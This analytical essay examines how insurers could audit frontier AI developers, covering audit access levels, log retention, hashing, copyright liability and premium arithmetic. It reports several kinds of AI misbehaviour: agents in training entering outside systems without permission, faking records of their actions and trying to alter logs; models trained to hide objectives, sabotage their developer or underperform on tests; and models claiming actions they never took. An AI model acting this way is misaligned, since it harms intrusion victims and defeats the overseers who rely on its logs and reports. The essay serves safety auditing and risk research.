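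An auditor with black-box access can question the model and read its answers. White-box access adds the weights, the numbers the model learned in training, so that specialists can study how it reaches an answer. Gray-box access falls between the two. None of these includes the company's paperwork, so even an auditor with all the weights might not know that an engineer had objected to the release.

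*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) combines technical access and paperwork into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Brundage works for AVERI, which promotes independent audits of AI companies, and two co-authors work for the insurance start-up AIUC, so both organisations would benefit if insurers demanded such audits.

| Level | Duration | Main access | What auditors could still miss | Rough cost |
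|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions, a few internal documents, interviews with key staff | Differences between paperwork and practice, anything hidden on purpose | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months | Gray-box access, samples of logs and training data, decision records, past incidents | Problems outside the samples, secret training runs | $1 million or more |
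| AAL-3 | Several years | All weights, training data and detailed logs, any relevant staff | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs throughout, surprise inspections, checks on the chips | Entirely new ways to cheat | Several million dollars a year |

The costs are rough estimates. According to the paper, AAL-1 was achievable in January 2026, AAL-2 was expected to become possible by the middle of the year if companies invested in it, and AAL-3 and AAL-4 still needed research.

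AAL-2 looks like the minimum for a useful search, because AAL-1 auditors accept most of what the company tells them without checking it. At AAL-2, auditors repeat some of the company's tests and inspect the underlying logs, which gives them a fair chance of catching an applicant that ran 40 tests and submitted only 38. They still work from samples. If 20 documents in the training data contain the wrong dosing rule and the auditors read a random 1% of the data, they have an 18% chance of seeing at least one of those documents, and they would then have to recognise the mistake.

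A developer may refuse to show some records. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) proposes that auditors rate each stage of the system's life from 1 to 4 and use the lowest rating as the overall rating. If they can't get enough access to judge part of a stage, that stage receives a 1. A developer that opened everything except its training data would therefore score no better than one that opened nothing. That seems too harsh for setting a price, but it stops an applicant from gaining by hiding its worst records.

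### What the law makes developers keep

Developers already have to record some of this. The EU's AI Act requires most providers of general-purpose models to document how they trained and tested a model, including where the data came from, and to give this documentation to the AI Office on request. Providers must also publish a summary of the training content. Those whose models have "systemic risk" have further duties, such as documenting adversarial tests and reporting serious incidents. As Kierans and colleagues explain, the law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

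The Act requires the EU representative of a foreign developer to keep the technical documentation for ten years after the model's release. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, sets the same period for the developers themselves.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model. They may redact trade secrets and some other sensitive passages, but must keep the full text for five years. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The law focuses on catastrophes involving weapons, serious crimes or loss of control over a model, so a wrong dosing rule would probably fall outside it.

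New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have been more useful to insurers because it required developers to keep their test results for as long as they deployed the model plus five years, in enough detail for an outsider to repeat the tests. Amendments agreed with the governor then brought the law much closer to California's.

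None of these laws gives an insurer the right to inspect a developer's records, so the insurer would have to make access a condition of cover. Asking for the file that the developer already keeps for the AI Office could save both sides some work. That file describes the training and testing, but an underwriter would still need the raw logs to check the description.

### Will the logs last as long as the claims?

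Developers delete conversations much sooner than documents. In 2025, OpenAI's standard policy for businesses that connected their own software to its models was to keep inputs and outputs for up to 30 days. Customers with sensitive data, such as hospitals, could arrange for OpenAI to keep none. Anthropic kept conversations for up to two years if its systems had flagged them as breaking its rules. The table compares these periods with the seven years between the model's release and the kidney patients' claim in 2034.

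| Record | Kept for | Available in 2034? |
|---|---|---|
| Business customers' inputs and outputs at OpenAI | Up to 30 days | No |
| Logs of "high-risk" AI systems, once those EU duties apply | At least six months | Only if somebody kept them longer |
| Conversations flagged by Anthropic | Up to two years | No |
| Full text of documents blacked out under California law | Five years | Only if the developer kept it longer |
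| EU technical documentation | Ten years after release | Yes, until January 2037 |

In the earlier food-wrapper example, consumers develop cancer in 2050, and European law could let them sue until 2052. None of the records in the table last until 2050.

A lawsuit can stop the deletion. In May 2025, the court hearing the *New York Times*' copyright case ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT logs that it would otherwise have deleted, and the order applied to new chats until September. For the kidney patients, such an order would come years too late. Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers could require a structured forensic report before settling a major claim, but investigators can only write one if the evidence still exists.

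Storing the final version of the model would be better and cheaper than keeping every conversation for 25 years. Keeping the conversations would mean storing huge amounts of private medical and personal information that hackers could steal, and European privacy law generally forbids companies to keep personal data longer than they need it. If the developer stores the model, an expert can ask it the dosing question in 2034 and see whether the fault is there. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists, though not for insurance purposes. A stored model can't show what a particular doctor typed, but the hospital's medical records may show which dose the patient received.

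### Proving that nobody changed a record

An insurer that inspects a test log in 2027 needs to know that the log it sees in 2034 is the same one. It can check by comparing the files' hashes. A standard formula called SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a 64-character string, called a hash, and changing one letter of the file produces a completely different hash. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. The insurer can store the hash and leave the file with the developer, so it has fewer confidential documents to hand over if somebody sues.

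For a log that keeps growing, software can link the entries by including the previous hash in each new one:

hash of entry n = H(hash of entry n − 1, text of entry n)

If somebody edits entry 50, hash 50 and every later hash change. An insurer that holds hash 1,000 can detect a change to any of the first 1,000 entries. A digital signature shows whose secret key was used to approve an entry. A timestamp from an outside service shows that the entry existed by a certain date. The date matters because a hash made after a lawsuit begins doesn't prove what the log contained before then.

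Verifying the training data is harder. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud proposed that a developer hand over its data, training code and checkpoints. The verifier reruns a few stretches of the training and checks that each one ends close to the next checkpoint. A model also does slightly better on text it has just seen, which helps the verifier check whether the developer used the data it listed. The method caught many kinds of false claim in experiments, but it is weaker against small additions to the data. It also can't tell whether the data was correct, so the documents with the wrong kidney dose would pass because the developer did train on them.

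An insurer without the developer's cooperation has even less evidence. In 2024, Michael Duan and colleagues tested methods that use a language model's behaviour to infer whether a given text was in its training data. In most settings, the methods did barely better than random guessing.

Hashing makes later changes to a log detectable, but it doesn't prevent someone from writing false entries in the first place. The office of Rep. Casar, a Texas congressman, wrote to OpenAI that investigators of the Hugging Face attack had found agents faking some records of their own actions and trying to alter logs. An insurer would therefore want a separate system, which the agents can't access, to record their actions.

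Logs can also be incomplete. An insurer could look for missing training runs by counting computer time. Suppose a developer owns 100,000 AI chips, which gives it 876 million chip-hours a year, and its logs account for 850 million. The other 26 million could be repairs and idle time, but they would also be enough to run 10,000 chips for 15 weeks. Brundage and colleagues rely on this kind of accounting at AAL-3 to find undisclosed runs. It would find a large hidden run, but it can't show whether other records, such as emails, are missing.

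### Would a search have found the pirated books?

*Bartz v. Anthropic* is a good test of what data records can reveal. Three authors sued Anthropic in 2024, and in June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training an AI model on books was fair use, which copyright law allows. But he also found that Anthropic had violated the authors' rights by saving more than 7 million pirated books in a "central library", according to The Indian Express' *US judge approves Anthropic’s $1.5 billion settlement of copyright lawsuit*. Another judge gave the $1.5 billion copyright settlement final approval in July 2026. Los Angeles Times' *Judge approves Anthropic's $1.5-billion settlement with authors* (2026) puts the payment at about $3,000 per eligible work.

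A search would probably have found the pirated books. Alsup's ruling dates the downloads to 2021 and 2022 and names the sources, which included Library Genesis, a well-known pirate site. An auditor who asked in 2023 where the books came from and under what licence should have noticed millions of unlicensed files. Tests of the model wouldn't have revealed this, because a pirated copy of a book has the same text as a purchased one.

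The size of the bill would have been much harder to predict. The settlement covers more than 482,000 books, according to Associated Press' *Judge Approves a $1.5B Anthropic Settlement Over Books Used to Train Claude* (2026), so Anthropic had over 14 times as many files as there were eligible books. American law allows damages of $750 to $150,000 per work when the copying is wilful, or about $360 million to $72 billion for 482,000 works. The insurer's lawyers might also have worried mainly about the training, which the judge later allowed.

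As with asbestos, an insurer could have acted without forecasting the losses, for instance by excluding copyright claims once it saw where the files came from. It could also have told Anthropic to start buying books, which Anthropic later did by the million, but that wouldn't have undone the earlier copying. This assumes that Anthropic would have shown an insurer the list. TechSpot's *Anthropic's landmark $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors wins final court approval* (2026) reports that the settlement requires Anthropic to destroy the pirated files, so later insurers will be able to inspect only the paperwork. They will still need to read it, since some of the roughly 350 authors who opted out are suing separately.

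### The intrusions of 2026

In 2026, AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were training or testing entered other organisations' systems without permission. Both companies had logs of what their agents did. The dates below come from the companies' own accounts, except the Medicare dates, which come from documents the Australian government released.

| Systems entered | When | When the developer found out | Did a log review find it? |
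|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | 20 July | No, a security alert started the investigation |
| Australian Medicare statistics portal | 19 June, Australian time | By 12 August | Yes |
| Three organisations (Anthropic's models) | From April | 24 July | Yes |

OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face announced a break-in. The next day, the two companies compared the stolen credentials each had found and realised they were probably investigating the same attack.

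That discovery led to the other two. OpenAI began reviewing its earlier training and test runs and found the Medicare intrusion in mid-August, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). Bot Mutiny is a minor site, but its summary of OpenAI's statement fits the documents tabled in Australia's parliament. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports from those documents that the review spanned "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". OpenAI had the incident on file at least 29 days before it emailed the Australian agency. An insurer would also want to know about that delay, because victims can't limit the damage from an intrusion they don't know about.

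Anthropic started its own review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's public disclosure. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company says it checked 141,006 test runs and identified all three incidents by the next day. Evidence of the earliest incidents had been in its files since April. The two affected organisations it managed to reach hadn't noticed anything.

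These reviews worked because the companies searched everything and knew what to look for. Only six of Anthropic's 141,006 runs were involved in the incidents. An auditor reading 1,000 random runs would have had a 4% chance of seeing at least one of the six, and reading 10,000 would have raised that to only 36%. An insurer would do better to ask the developer to search all its logs and to have an independent party check how the search worked.

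The Hugging Face case is less encouraging, because OpenAI's staff had seen some of the evidence in time. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on. An internal team saw agents using the internet without permission around 26 May. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to a cybersecurity test, but they advised that nobody needed to stop it. A second alert, on 5 July, showed that agents had taken control of an internal system. OpenAI took that system offline, repaired it and resumed the tests on 7 July, four days before the break-in at Hugging Face began.

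An auditor who read the incident file on 6 July would have had good reason to ask for a longer pause. But an annual visit on a random date would have had about a one in eight chance of falling between the first sighting in May and the break-in. Even then, the auditor would have needed to see the responders' notes because, according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response didn't yet understand how significant the agents' activity was.

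## Can an audit find a defect that has not yet caused harm?

An auditor could have found OpenAI's warning signs by reading the right file, but a fault that nobody has noticed won't be in any file. To find one, an auditor has to examine the model itself, and success depends heavily on whether somebody has already thought of that type of fault.

### Three things to look for

An auditor may be looking for a documented fact, a known type of fault, or a fault that nobody has thought of.

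| Target | Example | Method | What a clean result means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documented fact | Downloads from a pirate library | Reading records | The files that the auditor read don't mention it |
| Known type of fault | Wrong drug doses | Asking questions with known answers | The fault is absent or uncommon on questions like those |
| Fault nobody has thought of | None that anyone can list in advance | Open-ended exploration of the model | These people, with these tools, didn't find one |

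The dosing error could belong in either of the last two rows. If the auditor has a list of drugs and asks about each one for patients with weak kidneys, the error will show up in the answer to a single question. If there are 2,000 drugs and 50 medical conditions that might change a dose, the auditor needs 100,000 questions, which a computer could ask overnight. But if the error appears only when the patient also takes a second drug, the auditor has to ask about roughly 2 million pairs of drugs for each of the 50 conditions. That is 100 million questions, and somebody has to know the right answer to each.

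### Why nobody can read a fault off the weights

A boiler inspector can see a crack while the boiler is shut down. A programmer reviewing ordinary hospital software can likewise find the line that sets the dose of a drug for patients with weak kidneys and compare it with a medical handbook. A language model has no such line, because its code mostly describes how to multiply and add numbers. The information about the drug is somewhere in billions of weights that also affect the model's answers about cooking and tax law.

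Interpretability researchers try to work out what those numbers do. One tool, the sparse autoencoder, splits the activity inside a model into features, each of which ideally responds to one recognisable idea. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such tools help an auditor. The researchers made 56 versions of an open model, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or inventing citations, and trained the versions not to admit to it. An AI agent investigated each version and submitted ten guesses. The researchers counted the attempt as a success if any guess was right, which is generous, since an insurer given ten suspected faults would still have a lot of checking to do.

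One planted behaviour was scepticism about laws regulating AI. In one version of the model with this behaviour, the agent identified it in 1 of 16 attempts using ordinary chat, and in 8 of 16 when it also had a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder displayed features about regulation and criticism of government. Another planted behaviour was cheating on impossible programming problems by writing in the expected answers. The autoencoder displayed features about the format of programming problems, but the agents asked general coding questions and missed the cheating.

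Across the whole collection, tools that look inside the model helped only on the versions that were easiest to audit, where they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On versions with stronger training against confessing, they did slightly worse than chat alone. The agent's best tool, with a success rate of 58.0%, used a second AI to write many varied prompts and didn't look inside the model. The agent was a fairly small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and Sheshadri and colleagues think more capable agents may make better use of the same tools.

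Interpretability seems even less useful for the dosing error. Features for the drug and for kidney disease would look normal, because any good medical model needs both. The auditor would have to know the correct dose to notice anything wrong, and could then simply ask the model for the dose and check its answer.

### Four teams and a hidden objective

The best-known experiment with human auditors is *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, which Samuel Marks and colleagues, mostly from Anthropic, published in 2025. They trained a model to seek high scores from the program that graded its answers during training, even where the program's scoring was flawed. The researchers invented the flaws, such as higher scores for recipes with chocolate where it didn't belong, and taught the model about them through fake documents. They also trained the model to hide its objective.

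Four teams then had up to three days to find out what was wrong with the model. Three of them had the weights and the training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model questions, as a customer would, and did not find it.

With only one team in that position, it's hard to know whether better access or better auditors made the difference. But another auditing game, by Jordan Taylor and colleagues (2025), also suggests that access matters. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, black-box access wasn't enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

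Training data was useful because the fake documents described the mistakes that the model had learned to exploit. It could help in the dosing case for the same reason. An auditor who searched the training data for the drug's name could find every document with the wrong rule, while a small random sample would probably miss them. The auditor would still need a reason to search for that drug.

### Automated auditors

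Human experts are expensive, and once they know the answer they can't play the same game again. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from July 2025, therefore used AI agents as auditors instead. One agent played the Marks game with interpretability tools and a way to search the training data. It tended to fixate on its first ideas, and it did better when the researchers ran many copies and pooled their findings. Anthropic had also used the game while developing this agent, and it warns that the results may be unrepresentative. Another agent held hundreds of conversations with models that had planted behaviours.

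In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a lighter version of the audit Anthropic runs before releasing a model. They trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two harmless ones. An automated agent produced about 2,100 transcripts per model, and a researcher then had two hours to sort the saboteurs from the harmless models.

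| Experiment | Auditor | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues | Human teams with weights and training data | 3 of 3 teams |
| Marks and colleagues | Human team that could only ask questions | 0 of 1 |
| Anthropic, same game | One agent | 13% of attempts |
| Anthropic, same game | Many agents, findings pooled | 42% |
| Anthropic, ten planted behaviours | Agent holding conversations | 7 of 10 |
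| Sheshadri and colleagues | Agent with ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Agent with its best tool | 58.0% |
| Treutlein and colleagues | Human working with an agent | All five models sorted correctly |
| Treutlein and colleagues | The agent alone | 1 of 3 saboteurs found |

In the last experiment, the agent had collected clear evidence against all three saboteurs. It missed two of them because it lost the incriminating conversations when summarising thousands of transcripts, many of which contained other odd behaviour. The researcher caught them by reading the transcripts with the worst scores. An insurer that received only the agent's summary would have passed two models that were openly sabotaging their developer.

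The researcher also saw warning signs in the harmless models, although he put the chance that either was a saboteur below 50%. An insurer that refused cover whenever an auditor reported a warning sign would have rejected all five models. False alarms were also a problem in AuditBench, where one tool meant to make the models more honest often led them to admit to faults they didn't have. The agent's success rate with that tool fell to 22.3%.

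Anthropic staff wrote or co-wrote all of these studies, and the company has an interest in showing that its audits work. But the results are not especially flattering, which makes them easier to believe.

### How planted faults differ from natural ones

Researchers plant faults because they need to know the right answer to score the auditor. In most of these games, the auditors know that there is something to find and can keep looking until they find it. A real auditor who has found nothing after a week doesn't know whether to stop, because the model may be sound or the fault may be well hidden.

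Planted faults may also be easier to find than natural ones. Researchers usually add them with a short period of extra training on one subject, which changes a small part of the model and can leave traces that a specialist can recognise. A natural fault may emerge gradually from months of training on trillions of words. Sheshadri and colleagues found that success also depends heavily on how a fault is planted. The agent's average success rate was 51.3% on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest.

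On the other hand, the researchers trained many of these models to hide the fault, while the model in the dosing case gives the wrong dose to anyone who asks. Its error is hard to find because it appears in only one narrow situation, whereas a model that flatters its users does so in nearly every conversation. The closest planted example was a model that gave Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback and treated everyone else normally. The agent rarely discovered this through ordinary chat.

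Auditors have found faults that nobody planted. Anthropic used its conversational agent to examine Claude 4 before release and found several, but nobody knows how many others the agent missed. The success rates in the table are therefore more useful for comparing auditors than for estimating the share of real defects an audit would catch.

### What a clean test record proves

For a known type of fault, the auditor can at least put a number on the result. Suppose a model fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of no failures in n trials is

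(1 − p)ⁿ

If an audit finds no failures in n cases, the auditor can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n, because a rate that high would leave only a 5% chance of finding none. Medical researchers call this the rule of three and use it for side effects that didn't appear in a trial. It gives an upper limit, so the true rate may be much lower, or zero. The table applies the rule to a model with 100 million uses a day.

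| Trials without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures a day at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 300,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 30,000 |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 300 |
| 300 million | One in 100 million | 1 |

*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug safety, notes that the rule also applies to subgroups of patients. This matters when a test covers many subjects. If only 50 of 10,000 clean trials concerned patients with weak kidneys, the upper limit for those patients is 6%, not 0.03%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* says that readers of a report of zero events should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them.

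The same arithmetic applies to safety-critical software. Rushby (2009), in *Software Verification and System Assurance*, explains that a software fault causes a failure every time the circumstances that trigger it arise, so the failure rate depends on how often they arise. In the dosing case, suppose one use in 100 million concerns the drug in a patient with weak kidneys. At 100 million uses a day, that is one patient a day, or about 700 in two years. A random sample of 10,000 uses would have a one in 10,000 chance of including such a patient. It is far more efficient for auditors to choose questions deliberately, provided someone thinks of the right one.

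Rushby considers random testing feasible for failure rates down to about one in 10,000. But computing is cheaper now, and a language model can answer many questions at once. At one cent each, 300 million short questions would cost $3 million, which a frontier developer could afford. Marking the answers would be harder. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) noted in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that as faster computers made longer tests possible, doubts about whether the tester could tell success from failure became more important. No group of doctors could check 300 million doses, so another AI model would probably do the marking. If that model had learned the same wrong rule from the same documents, it would mark every dangerous answer as correct.

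Tasks that take hours are also much harder to test than short questions. Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, considered a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. A single failure would take about 10 billion hours of testing to observe, or more than a million years with one copy of the system. A developer could run a million copies of an AI agent at once and finish in about 14 months, but at $1 an hour for each copy, the test would cost $10 billion.

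What an agent's clean record shows also depends on how much progress the agent loses when it fails. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers a dangerous task with four steps. Auditors test each step ten times, and the agent fails every time. Under the paper's assumptions, they can then be 97.5% confident that the agent has at most a 1% chance of completing the whole task within a certain number of attempts at individual steps. That number is 185 if each failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but only 10 if the agent keeps its progress. An auditor therefore needs to know, for example, whether a hacking agent that fails at the third step still has the password it stole at the first.

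### Estimating failures too rare to see

Repeating a request can reveal harmful behavior that a single answer misses. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of five fairly small open models on 313 harmful requests. When each request got one answer, Llama 3.1 8B responded harmfully to 1.6% of them. When the researchers repeated each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

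They then developed a method that estimates such rates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For instance, it can estimate a failure rate of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. The method requires access to the model's internals, which would give an insurer a reason to ask for more access than a customer has. It also needs a reliable way to recognise a harmful answer, so it can't find a fault that nobody has thought of.

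Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict failures in large deployments from small tests. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse came within a factor of ten of the true value. A tenfold error could turn a $1 million pure premium into $10 million, but the forecast may still be better than no estimate. The forecasts worked over increases of up to a thousandfold, but going from 1,000 test questions to 100 million daily uses is a hundred-thousandfold increase.

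An outsider can attempt something similar without seeing the weights. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimates how often severe behaviour occurs under a specified set of prompts, including for commercial models that its researchers could only query. The estimates agreed with direct sampling where the researchers could compare them. The researchers make no claim about accuracy at much lower rates, which would matter most to the insurer of a widely used model.

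### How real use departs from the test

These calculations are valid only if the test questions resemble real ones. An auditor might type a question that names the drug, the patient's weight and their kidney function, while a tired doctor might paste in three pages of notes that misspell the drug and mention the kidneys only in a blood test result. Angell and colleagues found that even ordinary rewording could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

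Automated audits often look artificial. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, scored how well audit transcripts passed for real coding sessions. The average score rose from 4.6% to 32.8% when they gave the auditing agent instructions, tools and code from real deployments. A developer has these materials, but an outside auditor usually has to ask for them. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) describes another approach, in which the auditor takes over partway through a real, publicly available coding session.

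Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger found that more realism made no significant difference to how often the models cheated. But *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) reports that more realistic audits exposed behaviour that simpler ones had missed. The number of transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 went along with a harmful request to a worrying degree rose from 4 to 19. The longer audits also caught models claiming to have done things they hadn't, such as sending an email when they had no tool for it. The simpler audits were too short and offered too few tools for this to happen.

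Some models behave differently when they recognise they are being tested. Theoretical work in cryptography shows that a malicious developer could plant certain faults that no feasible amount of testing would reveal.

### What an auditor can honestly certify

No auditor can certify that a frontier model has no latent defects, because nobody can test every possible conversation with it. Bertolino and Strigini wrote in *On the use of testability measures for dependability assessment* (1996) that only exhaustive testing could prove that an ordinary program has no faults.

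Aviation regulators faced a similar problem. Some aircraft systems must fail no more than about once per billion flight hours, and testing can't demonstrate a rate that low, so regulators turned to checking how the manufacturer wrote the software. The standard that Rushby describes has 66 objectives for the most critical programs and 28 for a much less critical class. Littlewood and Strigini think this is a reasonable way to get good software but object that following good practice doesn't guarantee a particular failure rate. An AI auditor could likewise confirm that a developer tested every release and investigated every alert, but couldn't calculate the chance of a claim from that.

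An honest certificate would state what the auditor examined and how well the method works. The table gives invented examples.

| Claim that goes too far | Claim the evidence could support |
|---|---|
| The developer used no pirated books | We traced every listed data source to a licence, but couldn't check for sources missing from the list |
| The model gives safe doses | This version made no errors on 10,000 questions drawn at random from hospital use and marked by pharmacists, so its error rate on such questions is probably below 0.03% |
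| The model has no hidden faults | Our team searched for three weeks with the weights and training data and found none; in a blind trial, the same team found 7 of 10 planted faults |

The blind trial in the last row would be useful for an insurer to request. The insurer could give auditors several altered models alongside the applicant's own and see which faults they find, much as Treutlein and colleagues did. If an auditor finds none of the planted faults, a clean result on the real model shouldn't inspire much confidence. The planted faults would need to resemble the ones that lead to claims, so a medical insurer might include a model altered to recommend a few wrong doses.

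An auditor can draw stronger conclusions about a simple safeguard than about the model it checks. In the dosing case, the hospital software could compare every suggested dose with a fixed table of maximum doses, which a pharmacist could check line by line. Rushby describes a result for such pairs, in which multiplying the chance that the complex system fails by the chance that the simple one has any flaw gives an upper limit on the chance that both fail together. If the model suggests an excessive dose once in 10,000 uses, and the auditor thinks there is a one in 1,000 chance that the checker is flawed, the risk of an excessive dose getting past the checker is at most about one in 10 million per use. The table would need separate limits for patients with weak kidneys, and it wouldn't catch a dose that was too low.

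## How much would an audit change the price?

A clean audit could halve an insurer's expected claims on a policy and still lower the price by less than a fifth, because expected claims are only one part of the premium and an audit may have little effect on the rest. The discount also depends on numbers an auditor can't supply, such as how common defects are and how much courts will award.

### What goes into the price

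On top of the pure premium, the insurer charges for its expenses and profit, and for the capital it must keep available in case of a bad year. Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki (2021), in *Algorithmic Insurance*, write this as

premium = (1 + μ) × E + r × (T − E)

where E is the pure premium, T is the average cost of claims in the worst years, μ covers expenses and profit, and r is the yearly cost of capital. They set μ at 15%, based on medical malpractice insurance, and r at 6%, the rate in European insurance rules.

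Suppose a one-year policy has a 2.5% chance of a $200 million claim and no chance of any other. The pure premium is $5 million, and expenses and profit add $0.75 million. The worst 1% of years all contain the claim, so an insurer that plans for those years needs $195 million on top of the pure premium. At 6%, that capital costs $11.7 million. The quoted price is about $17.5 million, and two thirds of it pays for capital. An insurer with many unrelated policies could hold less capital for each one, but AI policies may be related.

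### What can stand in for past claims

Without past claims, an insurer of frontier AI needs substitutes. The first is a measure of exposure, which is how much opportunity there is for something to go wrong. Insurers usually measure it by revenue or headcount. Trout and colleagues would prefer to measure usage directly, for example by counting customers' requests to a model, much as some car insurers track miles driven.

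A price per use can go out of date quickly. AIUC, Trout's employer, estimated that each year from 2023 to 2025, recorded AI incidents roughly doubled while usage grew about 4.5-fold, so incidents per use fell by about 80% over the period. If the average incident still cost the same, an insurer that fixed its price per use in 2023 would have charged about five times too much by 2025. Trout and colleagues call the data too noisy for strong conclusions and think the worst incidents are getting more expensive.

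One proposal is to estimate the cost of a claim from similar harm caused without AI. A chatbot that copies a protected text, for example, creates much the same legal problem as an employee who does so. Red-teaming can then show how severe the harm might be, for instance by finding the most sensitive file that testers can trick an agent into leaking.

Experts can also estimate the chance of a disaster, or describe one in detail and add up its cost. Trout reviewed how insurers had priced cyber attacks, pandemics, nuclear accidents and terrorism. He found they coped fairly well with dangers they knew about but couldn't measure, and failed ruinously with dangers they hadn't considered. One of his examples is NotPetya, a 2017 cyber attack that cost insurers about $3 billion. Cyber insurers still paid only 32.4% of that year's premiums in claims. That figure probably overstates how well insurers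 did, because some of the largest NotPetya claims, including the drug company Merck's, were made on property policies whose insurers hadn't priced for a cyber attack.

### One defective model in ten

Suppose experts think one model in ten has a latent defect, and that a defect has a 25% chance of causing a covered loss of $200 million during the policy. A defective model costs the insurer $50 million on average and a sound one costs nothing, so the pure premium for an unexamined model is $5 million. An audit flags 60% of defective models but also 10% of sound ones. With 1,000 models, the results would look like this.

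| Audit result | Defective models | Sound models | Chance of a defect | Pure premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 60 | 90 | 40% | $20 million |
| Cleared | 40 | 810 | 4.7% | $2.35 million |
| All models | 100 | 900 | 10% | $5 million |

Most of the flagged models are sound because sound models are much more common. A weaker audit that catches 20% of defects would leave 80 defective models among the 890 it clears, and the pure premium for a cleared model would fall only to about $4.5 million. In the experiments with planted faults, auditors found from 13% to 100% of the faults, so an insurer can't assume 60%.

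An insurer using the same loadings as before and planning for the worst 1% of years would charge $17.5 million without an audit, $14.6 million for a cleared model and $33.8 million for a flagged one. Clearance more than halves the pure premium but lowers the price by only 17%, because a cleared model could still cause a $200 million loss and the insurer still needs capital to cover it.

That result depends heavily on how cautious the insurer is. In their case study, Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki plan for the worst 5% of years. If an insurer did the same, half of those years would include the loss for an unexamined model, but fewer than a quarter would for a cleared one. Clearance would then cut the price by 53%, from $11.5 million to $5.4 million.

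Insurers in other lines have adjusted premiums for safety. Trout and colleagues report that nuclear insurers have varied premiums by up to about 40% based on engineers' safety reports, and that cyber insurers give up to 25% off for excellent security. Malpractice insurers once gave anaesthetists 15% to 25% off for adopting safer practices.

### How much does the insurer learn?

Xu and colleagues show how to measure the value of extra information for pricing. If an insurer sets each price at the expected claims cost, the information reduces its average squared error by exactly the variance of the new prices. In the example, 15% of models get a price of $20 million and the rest get $2.35 million. In units of millions of dollars squared, those prices have a variance of about 40 and the losses have a variance of 975, so the audit removes about 4% of the squared error.

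Even a perfect audit would remove only 23%, because a defective model causes a covered loss just one time in four. An audit can sort models into better and worse risks, but the insurer will still struggle to predict which policies will lead to a claim.

### Repair, refusal and the cost of looking

The audit doesn't reduce total claims by itself. The 150 flagged models at $20 million each and the 850 cleared ones at $2.35 million each still cost $5 million on average, so the insurer has only moved some of the cost from the cleared models to the flagged ones.

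If the insurer refuses to cover flagged models, its expected claims fall from $5 billion to $2 billion. But the refused models still have $3 billion in expected losses, and if their developers release them anyway, the developers or the injured people will bear those losses.

Repair reduces the total. If developers fix all 60 of the defects that the audit flags, 40 remain among the 1,000 models, and the average pure premium falls to $2 million. That saves $3 million per model. More generally, the saving is

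share of defective models × share of defects found × expected loss from a defect

or 10% × 60% × $50 million. Brundage and colleagues put the cost of an audit that samples logs and training data at $1 million or more. Suppose it costs $1 million, and that investigating each flagged model costs another $1 million, which comes to $150,000 when spread across all the models. The net gain is then $1.85 million per model, before the cost of the repairs. At 20% detection, the saving is only $1 million, and the audit loses money.

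A low policy limit reduces the insurer's share of the savings from repair. With a $50 million limit, about the most that a single specialist AI insurer now offers, the pure premium is $1.25 million. Repair saves the insurer $0.75 million, so it wouldn't spend $1 million on an audit. The developer gains the other $2.25 million, provided it could have paid the part of the loss above the limit.

### What if one in ten is wrong?

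Nobody knows what share of frontier models have a defect that could lead to a $200 million claim. The next table assumes the same audit and changes only that share.

| Share defective | Unexamined | Flagged | Cleared | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $1 million | $5.5 million | $0.45 million | 11% |
| 10% | $5 million | $20 million | $2.35 million | 15% |
| 30% | $15 million | $36 million | $8 million | 25% |

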